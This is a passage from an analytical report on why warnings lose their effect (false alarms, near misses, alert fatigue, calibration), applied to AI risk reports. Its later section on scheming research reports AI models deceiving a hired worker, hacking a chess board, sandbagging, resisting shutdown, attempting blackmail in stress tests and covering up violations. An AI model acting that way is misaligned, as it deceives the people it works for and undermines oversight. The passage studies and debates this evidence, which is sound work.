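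The drop in offers looks even smaller when compared with the difference between the forecasters' records. Over the first nine seasons, about 25% of the accurate forecaster's warnings were false, compared with 58% of the overcautious one's. A participant who cared only about average winnings and judged by the record alone should have cut the offer from about 373 points to about 211. The actual cut was 25 points. The stated probabilities affected offers much more than past errors did, so participants apparently kept using the forecasts despite a poor record.

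By contrast, participants whose forecaster missed disasters by giving too few warnings offered more for protection than the accurate group did, both after a warning (349 points) and without one (202 points against 170). They seem to have learned that the world was dangerous and bought protection whatever the forecast.

Laboratory studies of machine alarms suggest a stronger effect. In *Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss and colleagues (1995) gave 138 students a demanding task while alarms sounded that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. According to Lim and colleagues' summary, people respond in proportion to how likely they think an alarm is to be true. Responding to a false alarm takes a student's attention away from the task, so ignoring some alarms is reasonable. But someone who responds to a quarter of alarms, when a quarter are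 true, may ignore a true one.

### Close calls

All these figures depend on what counts as a false alarm. In a 2007 paper on tornado warnings that mislabelled the ratio as a rate, Barnes and colleagues argued that the usual yes-or-no scoring table lumps close calls together with warnings that had no basis. If a tornado touches down just outside the warned area, the warning is false in the official record, though residents who can see the damage down the road may be glad they took cover. Barnes and colleagues proposed treating accuracy as a continuum.

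Many of the people Trainor and colleagues interviewed drew a similar distinction without prompting. Most who understood a false alarm as a predicted event that did not happen also commented on whether the warning had been justified. If people judge a source by its reasons as well as the outcome, the official false alarm ratio overstates how much credibility the source is losing.

A near miss can also make people complacent. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested this in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), with participants who included NASA staff. Participants read about a space project manager who made the same decisions in every version, but whose project succeeded, failed, or succeeded only by luck. They judged the lucky manager much as they judged the successful one. In another experiment, people who knew of earlier near misses chose the riskier option more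 often because it felt less dangerous to them.

This error can be large. Suppose a company's safeguards are either sound or weak, and its leaders put the chance that they are weak at 20%. Sound safeguards develop a serious gap in 5% of product launches and weak ones in 40%, and one gap in ten leads to harm. After a launch, engineers find a gap that has done no harm. The leaders should raise their estimate from 20% to 67%, because gaps are eight times as common under weak safeguards. A leader who records only that no harm occurred will instead lower it to 19%.

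When Anthropic found the long-unnoticed gap in its classifier, it avoided this error by worsening its rating rather than treating the absence of a known attack as reassurance. Warnings are harder to classify when added safeguards may have prevented an attack, because telling a false alarm from a close call on Barnes and colleagues' continuum requires knowing how near the harm came.

Tornado survivors may make the same mistake as Dillon and Tinsley's managers. When Lim and colleagues asked why people had not acted on a warning, 868 respondents chose the answer that a previous experience had indicated they were not in danger, while only 459 said they had not believed the alert was accurate. The previous experience could have been a false alarm, but it could also have been a real storm that missed the house, in which case people learned to ignore the next warning even though the earlier one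 was right.

### What carries over to a company's leadership

No one in these studies was deciding whether to release an AI model. The premises may be much more or less true of a dozen executives who read every risk report than of the population of Alabama.

Most warnings of the gravest AI dangers appear not to be followed by harm, though nobody keeps a tally like the Weather Service's. Executives should be far better than the public at noticing when a warning comes to nothing, because they know who wrote it, remember what they gave up because of it, and usually find out what happened next. The premise that people notice false alarms is the one that fails most clearly for tornadoes, but it is probably the safest one for a company's leadership, provided that the warning was specific enough to be wrong.

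For leaders, the most doubtful premise is that false alarms reduce trust. They can ask the assessor for the evidence and decide whether the warning was reasonable when it was made. Ordinary citizens can rarely do this. Experts in other fields have kept responding to true alerts under similar conditions. In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) looked for a cry-wolf effect among controllers whose system often warned of collisions that were not going to happen. Controllers at centres with more false alerts ignored more alerts, but there was no sign that they ignored true ones or reacted more slowly.

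However, controllers can check an alert against the radar and learn within minutes whether it was right, while executives can't check a warning about catastrophic misuse this way and may never learn whether it was correct. Acting on the warning may also mean delaying a product while competitors release theirs, which is a much greater sacrifice than a short stay in a cellar. Leaders who would rather not act could use earlier false alarms as an excuse, even if those alarms had not changed their opinion of the assessor.

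Experiments suggest that lower trust modestly weakens people's response to warnings, at least when they see a probability with each warning, but the field evidence is divided. There are good reasons to expect either a smaller or a larger effect on a company's leadership, and no study settles which. Near-miss bias has more direct support, since Dillon and Tinsley's participants included people from an organisation that manages dangerous technology. This bias can also weaken the response to an assessor who has never raised a false alarm.

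## How volume and repetition reduce responses

Unlike the cry-wolf effect, alert fatigue doesn't require false alarms, because the number or repetition of warnings is enough to cause it. A doctor who gets 50 warnings a day and needs ten minutes for each would have to spend more than eight hours on them, so some will go unanswered even if she trusts them all. To reduce alert fatigue, a source has to send fewer warnings, even if they are all true, whereas to regain lost trust it has to be right more often.

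Most of the evidence comes from hospitals and clinics, where software logs each alert and what the clinician did about it. AHRQ PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer funded by a US health agency, cites a hospital whose 66 adult intensive care beds generated more than two million alerts in a month, or 187 per patient per day. Most such alerts are clinically unimportant, which makes it hard to tell whether clinicians ignore them out of fatigue or distrust. A clinician interviewed in Boston for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* often disagreed with the hospital's sepsis flag and doubted that it had ever helped to catch a new case. A colleague who valued the flag might still dismiss it because six other alerts were on the screen, and the log would not show which reason applied.

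### Overload, repetition and desensitisation

Overload occurs when more warnings arrive together than the reader has time for. If overload is reducing responses, the response to each warning should fall as the number of competing warnings rises, and recover once there are fewer.

A reader who has already considered a warning and decided how to respond has no reason to reconsider it when it is repeated without new information. This predicts that people ignore repeats but still pay attention to new warnings from the same source.

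Desensitisation means that people become so used to a warning that they barely notice it. If this happens, responses should be strongest when the warning is new and weaken with repeated exposure, even if readers have plenty of time and each warning concerns a different case.

A doctor might skip a vaccination reminder because four others appeared with it (overload), because the patient refused the vaccine last month (repetition), or because she no longer notices the box on the screen (desensitisation).

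### Crowded screens and repeated reminders

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (2017), Ancker, Edwards and colleagues studied the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. Between January 2010 and June 2013, they received about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The median clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings, so the reminders are a better test of whether volume and repetition reduce responses.

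Clinicians who averaged one more reminder per visit were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder (95% interval 18% to 40%). About a quarter of reminders were repeats, meaning the same clinician had received the same reminder about the same patient within a year. Acceptance was 10% lower for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of repeats. The number of visits a clinician handled in a year made no detectable difference, so the number of reminders per visit seems to matter more than yearly workload.

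A 30% fall in the acceptance rate with each additional reminder could mean that clinicians were giving up, or that they had a fixed amount of time. At that rate, a clinician who accepts 40% of reminders when one appears per visit would accept 28% when two appear.

| Reminders per visit | Chance of accepting each | Accepted per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.40 |
| 2 | 28% | 0.56 |
| 3 | 20% | 0.59 |
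| 4 | 14% | 0.55 |
| 5 | 10% | 0.48 |

As reminders increase from two to four per visit, the clinician does about the same amount of recommended work, although the acceptance rate halves. The median clinician in the study received 3.2 reminders per visit, within that range. *A Closer Look at the “Right” Format for Clinical Decision Support* gives a real example. After a redesign, an alert appeared 4.92 times per patient instead of 1.12, but clinicians still clicked its link 0.67 times per patient. Clicks per alert therefore fell from about 60% to 14%.

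When readers have a fixed amount of time, an extra warning does little harm if they still pick out the important ones, but more if trivial warnings crowd out serious ones. Ancker and colleagues cite a small study of drug-interaction alerts that suggests crowding out happens. Expert reviewers identified the alerts that clinicians had wrongly dismissed, and the only factor associated with these errors was the number of noncritical alerts arriving at the same time. Volume may also affect memory. In a randomised trial of public health messages that Ancker and colleagues also describe, each additional message per week cut the odds of recalling a message's content by 41%.

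The New York figures come from comparing clinicians, so they do not prove that crowding and repetition caused the lower acceptance. Low acceptance could also cause repeats and crowded screens, because a patient whose vaccination reminder is dismissed stays unvaccinated and may trigger the reminder again at the next visit. Ancker and colleagues also used repeats as a stand-in for uninformative alerts, which they liken to false alarms, so repeats may have lowered acceptance partly because clinicians lost trust in the alerts. The finding on volume also conflicts with an influential earlier review they cite, which found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians dismissed.

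### Whether a warning wears out

*Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts* (Embi and Leonard, 2012) tracked how 178 physicians responded over 36 weeks to alerts about recruiting patients for one clinical trial. The response rate started at about 50%, fell by 2.7% in each two-week period and was still 35% in the last week, according to Health Data Management's *Study: Clinical Trial Alerts in EHRs Have Limitations*. (Ancker and colleagues quote the 2.7% as a weekly figure, but a weekly fall of that size would have left the rate below 20%.) The share of alerts that led to a referral fell much further, from about 33% to 9%, so the response rate alone misses most of the decline in what the alerts achieved.

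The study randomised who received the alerts but not how many each physician received, so it doesn't show that repetition caused the decline. Physicians may have referred their most suitable patients early, which would also explain why referrals fell faster than responses.

Ancker and colleagues looked for the same pattern in six newly introduced reminders, using monthly acceptance rates from 46 clinicians. Only the flu vaccination reminder showed an early peak followed by a drop, and the researchers suspect that patients seen later in the season had already been vaccinated elsewhere. They concluded that the data did not support desensitisation.

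The two results are compatible. Ancker and colleagues' estimated trends for the six reminders ranged from +0.16 to −0.34. If these are monthly changes on the logarithmic scale that such models normally use, Embi and Leonard's decline is about −0.06, and Ancker and colleagues' estimates were imprecise enough that they could easily have missed a decline of that size. The settings also differed. The New York clinicians were already receiving thousands of reminders a year, so they may have been tired of a new reminder from its first day. Embi and Leonard's alerts always promoted the same trial, so physicians who had decided against it learned little from seeing the alert again.

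In *Distinct components of alert fatigue in physicians’ responses*, Murad, Tsugawa and colleagues (2022) distinguished the alerts competing in one visit from those a physician had seen over the previous 90 days. They studied a single alert at the University of California, Los Angeles, which appeared in 55,649 visits with 418 physicians when a patient's questionnaire suggested at least mild depression. After they adjusted for differences among physicians and patients, the chance of a response changed with recent exposure as follows.

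| Alerts seen in the previous 90 days | Chance of responding to the depression alert |
|---|---|
| Under 125 | 39% |
| 125 to 333 | 42% |
| 334 to 720 | 32% |
| Over 720 | 20% |

Competing alerts in the same visit had a smaller effect. Physicians responded 35% of the time when there were none and 30% when there were three or more. The difference was clear only among physicians with a moderate number of recent alerts. Murad and colleagues suggest that physicians with few recent alerts could handle several at once, while those with the most were already responding so rarely that extra alerts made no difference.

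The depression alert had also been in use longer when physicians' exposure was higher, and the main model did not adjust for the date, so familiarity with this alert could account for some of the fall. The timing makes that less likely to be the main cause. Responses held at 50% to 60% from September 2017 to January 2019. In June 2019 the average number of competing alerts doubled from 0.6 to 1.2, and responses then declined gradually over many months. The decline began before a major software upgrade and the Covid-19 shutdown, the two events the researchers had expected to explain it. If other alerts were responsible, warnings from other sources can make people less likely to respond to a useful one.

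### When ignoring a warning is the right decision

An override occurs when a clinician dismisses an alert. Many overrides are correct, although researchers often treat a high override rate as a sign of fatigue. A doctor might dismiss a drug alert, for example, because the patient has taken the drug before without trouble. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of drug alerts and found average override rates from 46% to 96%. In the studies that judged the overrides, between 29% and 100% were appropriate. Pharmacists or physicians usually made these judgments by checking the overrides against guidelines and patients' charts.

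One of these studies covered more than 157,000 alerts to 1,718 outpatient providers around Boston. Fierce Healthcare's *Alert fatigue, overrides remain a safety threat* reported that the providers overrode 52% of the alerts and that 53% of those overrides were appropriate. About a quarter of all the alerts were therefore wrongly dismissed. Poly and colleagues report that providers overrode drug-allergy alerts and alerts about patients' kidney function at almost the same rate, 77% and 78%, but that reviewers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate and only 12% of the kidney overrides.

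In an intensive care study that Poly and colleagues describe, actual or potential harm from drugs followed 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 of every 100 appropriate ones. But an inappropriate override doesn't prove that the clinician was fatigued. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, argue that fatigued clinicians should dismiss every type of alert at similar rates. In the Boston study the rates differed by type. Clinicians there may therefore have underestimated particular dangers instead, perhaps because the alerts explained them badly, and sending fewer alerts would not solve that problem.

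Ray and colleagues searched for systematic reviews that measured alert fatigue and found that only one of the 22 they included gave an operational definition, meaning a rule for deciding whether fatigue is present. That review measured fatigue by the number of alerts, which assumes that more alerts mean more fatigue. Researchers need to test that assumption. Only three of the 22 reviews reported whether overrides were appropriate.

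Ray and colleagues propose defining fatigue as a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an earlier baseline, after controlling for other causes. Nobody has validated this measure yet, and none of the studies of clinicians' responses fully meets it. Ancker and colleagues studied more than a million alerts and could not check whether the alerts were appropriate, and Embi and Leonard's response rates do not show which alerts deserved a response. Murad and colleagues' study probably comes closest. Their alert gave physicians a suitable answer for most situations, including that the patient was already in treatment or had refused it, so physicians rarely had a good reason to leave it unanswered.

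### A reader who gets one report a quarter

Staff at an AI company who check dozens of automated misuse flags a day would be in much the same position as these clinicians. A director who reads a risk report every three months would not, and researchers have hardly studied such infrequent warnings. *Electronic health record nested pragmatic randomized controlled trial of a reminder system*, a plan for a trial of reminders to test patients' lithium levels, calls the risk of fatigue "relatively low" because the reminders come every six months. This assumption is reasonable for overload, but less so for repetition or desensitisation.

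The contents of four reports a year might overload a director, even though the number of reports will not. A director with two hours for the 186 pages of Anthropic's August report has about 40 seconds per page, and has to choose among the findings much as a doctor chooses among reminders. The volume that matters is the number of findings that require a decision, plus whatever else needs the director's attention that week. Ratings, memos and open letters from other sources could also reduce the attention directors give to the company's own report, if the pattern that Murad and colleagues found holds for directors.

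Repetition could be worse in quarterly reports than in a clinic. A danger that stays unresolved for a year appears in four reports, and three of those appearances (75%) are repeats, compared with a median of 26% for the New York clinicians. The 10% figure can't be applied so far outside the study's range, but a director who expects old material may well miss the one paragraph that has changed.

The first reading of a warning may matter most. When New York clinicians dismissed a reminder the first time, they dismissed later repeats 88% of the time, compared with 52% when they had accepted the first. Much of this gap may exist because their original reasons still applied. However, a repeated finding in a risk report can be informative because the company can usually do something about the danger. If the finding is still there after three months, the director learns that nobody has fixed it.

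Desensitisation may not require high volume. Embi and Leonard's study involved 907 alerts, according to Fierce Healthcare's *EHR alerts help recruit patients for clinical trials*. Each physician received about five, or one every seven weeks, yet responses fell by almost a third. If desensitisation depends on the number of exposures, a board could reach the same point after five quarterly reports, or a little over a year. If attention recovers between exposures, the three months between reports may be long enough to prevent desensitisation. None of these studies varied the interval between alerts, and Embi and Leonard's physicians may have been seeing many other alerts as well.

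The comparison with hospitals also fails because a clinician often has to respond to an alert alone and during a visit, whereas a board has weeks to respond and staff who read the reports for it. Fatigue might affect those staff first. If the person who summarises the reports stops mentioning a familiar danger, even alert directors cannot respond to it.

Clinical alerts also usually call for a specific action, and a pharmacist can check the patient's chart to judge whether ignoring the alert was reasonable. An AI risk report may call for a loosely defined action, and reviewers have no equivalent of the chart. A company that does nothing after several reports may be fatigued, but it may also have considered the warnings and rejected them, rightly or wrongly. To apply Ray and colleagues' measure, someone would have to record, from the first report onwards, whether the company acted on each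 finding, gave reasons for not acting, or did neither. Independent reviewers would then have to judge those decisions.

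## Whether warnings matched to real severity are acted on more

An assessor who is losing readers can issue fewer warnings or state more precisely how likely each danger is. LeClerc and Joslyn compared these two remedies in their road-salting experiment. LeClerc's doctoral dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), gives the full design and results.

### Salting the roads

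The experiment involved 354 psychology students, after exclusions. Each played the manager of a company that keeps a town's roads free of ice. On each of 60 nights, the student saw a forecast of the lowest temperature and decided whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000, and leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night brought a $5,000 penalty, so salting saved money on average when the chance of frost was above 20%.

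A control group saw only the forecast temperature. The other students also got advice from a computer program, which recommended salting whenever the chance of frost reached 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the group. Some of the advised students saw the chance of frost as well. It froze on 18 of the 60 nights.

| Program advises salting at | Nights it advised salting | False alarms | False alarm ratio | Freezing nights it missed |
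|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 68% | 0 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 64% | 2 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 6 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 53% | 11 |

(LeClerc calls the ratio a false alarm "rate".)

He measured compliance by comparing students' decisions with those of the control group. A score of 1.00 means the advice had no influence, and higher scores mean students followed it more. He measured decision quality by the expected cost per night, using the chance of frost rather than the actual weather so that luck didn't affect the results. The best possible strategy had an expected cost of $920 a night.

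| Group | Compliance | Trust (1 to 6) | Expected cost per night |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | – | 2.37 | $1,084 |
| Advice at 20% | 1.11 | 2.42 | $1,050 |
| Advice at 30%, so fewer false alarms | 1.10 | 2.69 | $1,033 |
| Advice at 20%, with the chance of frost | 1.20 | 2.83 | $991 |

Raising the warning threshold from 20% to 30% removed 11 of the 29 false alarms but made no statistically significant difference to compliance, trust or cost. Adding the chance of frost to the advice improved compliance and decisions, though the gain in trust was only marginally significant. Advice alone closed about a fifth of the gap between the control group and the best possible strategy, and advice with a probability closed more than half.

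The comparison is a little unfair to the first remedy. The higher level also removed four correct warnings, so the false alarm ratio fell only from 64% to 60%, a change few students would notice. The result shows that warning less often is an inefficient way to become more reliable, not that reliability is unimportant.

The program set to 10% advised salting on 56 of 60 nights, almost like the assessor who flags everything. Students followed it less than the program set to 20%, with average compliance of 1.05 against 1.16 across both formats. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) quotes LeClerc and Joslyn's claim that this was the first significant cry-wolf effect on weather decisions in a controlled experiment, although they considered its size moderate. In an earlier version of the task, nearly 60% of the salting advice proved false,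 and students followed the program for an average of three nights before abandoning it.

Showing students the chance of frost barely changed their compliance with the near-constant warnings (1.06 against 1.05), but it cut their expected cost from $1,084 to $1,028. They apparently used the number to decide when to ignore the program's advice, much of which wasn't worth following. A well-calibrated report should therefore produce more action when the danger justifies it and less when it doesn't.

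Trust was a poor guide to the quality of the advice. Among students who saw the chance of frost, those whose program was set to 40% gave the highest trust ratings, although that program missed 11 of the 18 freezing nights. People may like a warning system that rarely interrupts them.

The stated probabilities in this experiment were accurate, averaging 29%, and it froze on 30% of nights. LeClerc and Joslyn therefore compared accurate probabilities with none, not with exaggerated ones. Hembach-Stunden and colleagues' insurance experiment came closer to comparing accurate probabilities with exaggerated ones and found only a small effect.

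Accurate numbers can also discourage people from acting when they should. In LeClerc's earlier versions of the task, the penalty made salting worthwhile once the chance of frost reached about 17%. When the chance was between 17% and 23%, students who were shown that chance salted less often than students who saw only a temperature. A one-in-five chance probably felt too small to spend money on. Many warnings about the most serious AI dangers involve even smaller chances.

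### Confidence works until the errors show

The students in the salting experiment learned after every decision whether there had been a freeze. Studies of witnesses and advisers suggest this feedback is essential.

Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility*, asked people to judge witnesses in a mock trial. People initially found confident witnesses more believable than hesitant ones. After people learned that the witnesses had made an error, witnesses who had been sure of the mistaken detail lost more credibility than those who had expressed doubt about it, and could end up less credible. People seem to have judged witnesses by whether they knew the limits of their knowledge.

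The first study in *Cheap Talk and Credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) found the same. Participants could see how accurate their advisers had been, and they gave low ratings to advisers who were confident and wrong. In the second study, participants either couldn't find out an adviser's accuracy or had to pay to do so, and confident advisers had more influence whether or not they were right. Participants were also less interested in buying a confident adviser's record, so they were less likely to find out if that adviser had been inaccurate.

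Calibration therefore benefits an assessor when readers learn the outcomes. Readers of AI risk reports can learn whether a software flaw was real or whether a model reached a predicted test score. They will rarely learn whether a 5% estimate of the chance of catastrophe was right, so an assessor could exaggerate such risks, or always give overconfident reassurance about them, for years without losing influence.

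The way a calibrated assessor expresses uncertainty seems to affect how people judge the advice. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) reports 11 studies with 4,806 participants, who made forecasts after receiving advice and then rated the advice or chose between advisers. They thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but did not mark advisers down for giving a numerical probability, a range of outcomes, or a statement that one result was more likely than another. When choosing between advisers, they were more likely to pick the one who gave uncertain advice than the one who claimed certainty.

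This suggests that an assessor can state a 10% chance firmly. But the participants were making forecasts for a study, and people with a decision to make may want something simpler. LeClerc quotes a general in the US Army Corps of Engineers who told atmospheric scientists in 2013 that his people needed "less data and more decision-level information". Students in the salting experiment got the best results when they received both a recommendation and a probability.

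### What readers take "very unlikely" to mean

Many risk reports use words instead of probabilities. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, tried to make such words precise by defining "very likely" as a probability above 90% and "very unlikely" as one below 10%.

*Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) tested whether readers understood these terms. Participants read sentences from the panel's reports and said what probability each one conveyed. Their answers varied widely and tended to be closer to 50% than the panel intended, even among readers who had the table of definitions. Answers were closer to the intended meaning when the sentence gave the numerical range beside the words. *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic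 Statements around the World* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) found the same pattern in 24 countries.

Readers who take every probability phrase to mean something closer to 50% than the writer intended will underreact to grave warnings and overreact to mild ones. For example, a director might act only on risks of at least 20%, and an assessor might call a danger "very unlikely", meaning 5%. If the director takes that to mean 30%, she will take precautions she would have declined had she seen the number. This can happen even if the assessor is perfectly calibrated. Readers can differ just as much over company ratings such as "very low" and "somewhat unlikely", and a change from "very low" to "low" may mean much more to one reader than to another.

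### The dispute over "scheming"

Students in the salting experiment could rely on the numbers they saw. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that readers cannot yet rely on the claims made about scheming, a prominent topic in AI safety. An AI system schemes when it covertly and strategically pursues goals that its developers did not intend. After reviewing the research, they accept that scheming is possible in theory and want people to take the risk seriously, but they argue that researchers have made stronger claims than their evidence supports.

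They compare this work with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Researchers who had raised the animals noted the most impressive signs and seldom counted the rest. Herb Terrace, an early enthusiast, then recorded every session with his chimpanzee and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting it. After he published, funders withdrew from the whole field. The ape researchers had raised hopes rather than alarms, but their case shows that a field can lose support when its claims fail a check.

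Summerfield and colleagues first object to relying on anecdotes. In one famous story, from the system card for OpenAI's GPT-4, the model deceived a hired worker by claiming to be blind. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested the hiring website and did the browsing for the model.

Summerfield and colleagues also find that many studies lack a proper comparison. In one, researchers told models to answer dangerous questions wrongly, and the models did. The researchers took this as a warning that models might hide their abilities, but an obedient model would do the same. Another study reported that models cheated at chess. Summerfield and colleagues accept this for OpenAI's o3, which tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games. But the study also counted unexpected moves as hacks, and these might just have been bad moves.

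A third complaint is that researchers have no agreed theory of what would count as scheming, so an alarming story can take the place of evidence. In some experiments, researchers give a model two conflicting instructions, such as to finish a task at all costs and to shut down, and then report that it sometimes resists shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a model wavering between two desserts would be formally similar but would not alarm anyone. Finally, they object to describing models as "pretending" or "knowing" when the experiments show something more limited.

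Researchers who ran some of the criticised experiments agreed that estimating how often a model would misbehave requires controls. But they defended demonstrations as a way to test a developer's safeguards, since one counterexample refutes a developer's claim that its model always follows certain rules. They also said they had clearly presented a much-discussed blackmail scenario as a stress test, not as normal use.

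This is a reasonable defence of the experiments, but it limits the warnings they can support. A contrived scenario can justify a warning that a model is capable of blackmail, but not a warning that blackmail is likely. Readers who see only the headline may not notice the difference.

Mayne argues in *AI Safety Researchers Should Care About Eval Quality* that evaluations should first show which threats exist and then measure how severe each one is, combining its impact with how often it is likely to occur, so that funders can put money and staff where they do the most good. He suspects that frightening demonstrations attract more resources than they misdirect, but he thinks they also endanger the field's credibility, tie money to particular threats and make progress harder to measure. Mayne gives no data on these drawbacks, and the adviser studies suggest that credibility will suffer only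 if funders find out that the demonstrations were exaggerated.

Some people argue that scheming could be so catastrophic that researchers should accept weaker evidence for it. Summerfield and colleagues reply that letting the stakes affect the assessment of evidence encourages groupthink and confirmation bias. The stakes should instead affect how likely a disaster must be to justify action. A government may reasonably act on a 2% chance of disaster, but an assessor who reports that 2% as 30% takes that decision away from the government. LeClerc similarly objects to weather services adjusting their warning thresholds, because this imposes someone else's tolerance for risk on the public.

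Some later evidence is closer to what the critics wanted because it gives a rate, a setting and an explanation along with anecdotes. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model released to a limited group in 2026, Anthropic described how earlier versions had misbehaved when its own staff used them. It estimated that clear attempts to cover up a violation occurred in fewer than one in a million transcripts from its coding tool. It also judged that the model had been trying to finish its assigned tasks by unacceptable means and had no hidden goal of its own.

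Anthropic also admitted that it had not known how risky these versions were when it first deployed them internally. Its automated tests poorly imitated long sessions on networked computers, so they had not clearly shown how severe the problem could be. Artificial tests can therefore understate a danger as well as exaggerate it.

### Two results from one browser test

The Mythos system card also contains a result that is easy to misread. Anthropic gave the model 50 groups of crashes that an earlier model had found in Firefox 147, and five attempts to turn each group into a working attack, or 250 attempts in all. Anthropic reported elsewhere that the model succeeded 181 times (72.4%). Its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts.

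Almost every success relied on the same two flaws. When Anthropic repeated the test without them, the success rate fell to 4.4%, according to *Section 3*, an outside summary that transcribes the card's charts. The share of attempts with at least partial success hardly changed, going from 84.0% to 85.2%.

The model could reliably pick out the weakest points in a collection of known flaws and exploit them, with a success rate of 72.4%. Without those weak points, it often made some progress but seldom completed an exploit, and its success rate was 4.4%. Neither rate measures the chance that the model could break into an ordinary person's browser, because Anthropic ran the test without some of Firefox's main defences, and Mozilla, which makes the browser, had already fixed the flaws in version 148.

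The warning still matters at the lower figure, because an attacker may need only one serious flaw and many people run outdated software. Anthropic also found that the new model could fully exploit four different flaws, while its predecessor could exploit only one, and unreliably. A fair summary is that the model was much better at this task than earlier ones, but its success depended heavily on which flaws were present.

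Anthropic published both tests together and explained how they differed. Repeating only the 72% figure turns a fairly well-calibrated report into a poorly calibrated warning, much as happened when people retold the story of the hired worker. An assessor whose report will mostly reach people through summaries therefore has a reason to put the main qualification next to the headline number.

Mozilla's experience is a better check on the model's security abilities, though it concerns finding flaws, not exploiting them. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), most AI-generated security reports had been "unwanted slop" just a few months earlier. Anyone could quickly produce a plausible report, but developers needed a long time to find out it was wrong. The reports then became much better. Mythos found 271 previously unknown flaws in Firefox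 150, according to The Decoder's *Mozilla's agentic AI pipeline turns Claude Mythos Preview loose*. Mozilla fixed 423 security issues in April; the previous record was 76, in March.

This is unusually direct evidence of people in the AI field acting on warnings that matched real problems. Mozilla's developers acted on far more reports than before, so high volume did not prevent a response. One likely reason is that the system wrote and ran test cases to verify its findings. Developers could therefore check a flaw themselves without having to trust the source, whereas executives cannot check a warning of catastrophe this way.

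### Novices in the laboratory

Warnings that AI could help amateurs make biological weapons have strongly influenced AI companies. Several companies added safeguards in 2025 as a precaution, because their tests could not rule out such help. Much of the concern came from written tests, on which leading models outperformed experts. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) examined whether the models' knowledge helped beginners in a real laboratory.

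The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet without AI. The models ran without the safety filters that screen for dangerous requests. The staff assessing the results did not know which group a sample came from.

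Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the core sequence of three tasks. With so few successes, the difference means very little. The 95% interval for the ratio of their success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubled it.

Other measures suggest that AI gave some help. The AI group succeeded more often in four of the five tasks, most clearly in growing cells (69% against 55%). For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more of the AI group reached the step. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

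Before the results were known, biology experts and people with strong forecasting records predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would complete the sequence. Both figures were too high, and the AI group's was about five times the actual rate. But the forecasters expected AI to multiply success by about 2.25, which lies inside both intervals. The trial gives strong evidence that they underestimated how hard the work was, but only weak evidence that they overestimated how much AI would help.

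A larger trial might have settled the second question. Hong and colleagues calculated that their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The difference between 5.2% and 6.6% therefore doesn't prove that the warnings were false, and citing it as proof is the same mistake as citing the 72% without the 4.4%.

Between the second and eighth weeks, participants using AI came to think it less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

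The trial could overstate or understate the risk of a real attack. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, separated the work into distinct tasks and simplified some of them, so a success would not have shown that a novice could make a weapon unaided. But participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and a determined group could practise for longer or include someone with experience.

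The models are also more than a year old. Participants began with systems such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and got GPT-5 only in the final weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that leading models could do. An assessor matching a warning to this evidence could have written that mid-2025 models probably gave beginners modest help with individual tasks, that a doubling of success was still possible, and that newer models needed their own trial.

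## How unlikely a danger can be and still deserve a warning

The laboratory trial of novices did not rule out that AI doubles a beginner's chance of success. Whether such a possibility deserves a warning depends on how likely it is, how burdensome a response would be, and how much harm the response would prevent.

Suppose a precaution costs *C* whether or not the danger is real, and prevents a loss of *L* if it is. If the danger has probability *p*, doing nothing costs *pL* on average. The precaution is worth taking when *pL* is greater than *C*, which gives the action threshold:

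*p* > *C*/*L*.

In LeClerc and Joslyn's salting task, *C* was $1,000 and *L* was $5,000, so the threshold was 20%. If a precaution prevents only a fraction *e* of the loss, the threshold rises to *C*/(*eL*). A safeguard that stops half of all attacks is therefore justified only when the probability of an attack is at least twice the threshold for a safeguard that costs the same and stops them all.

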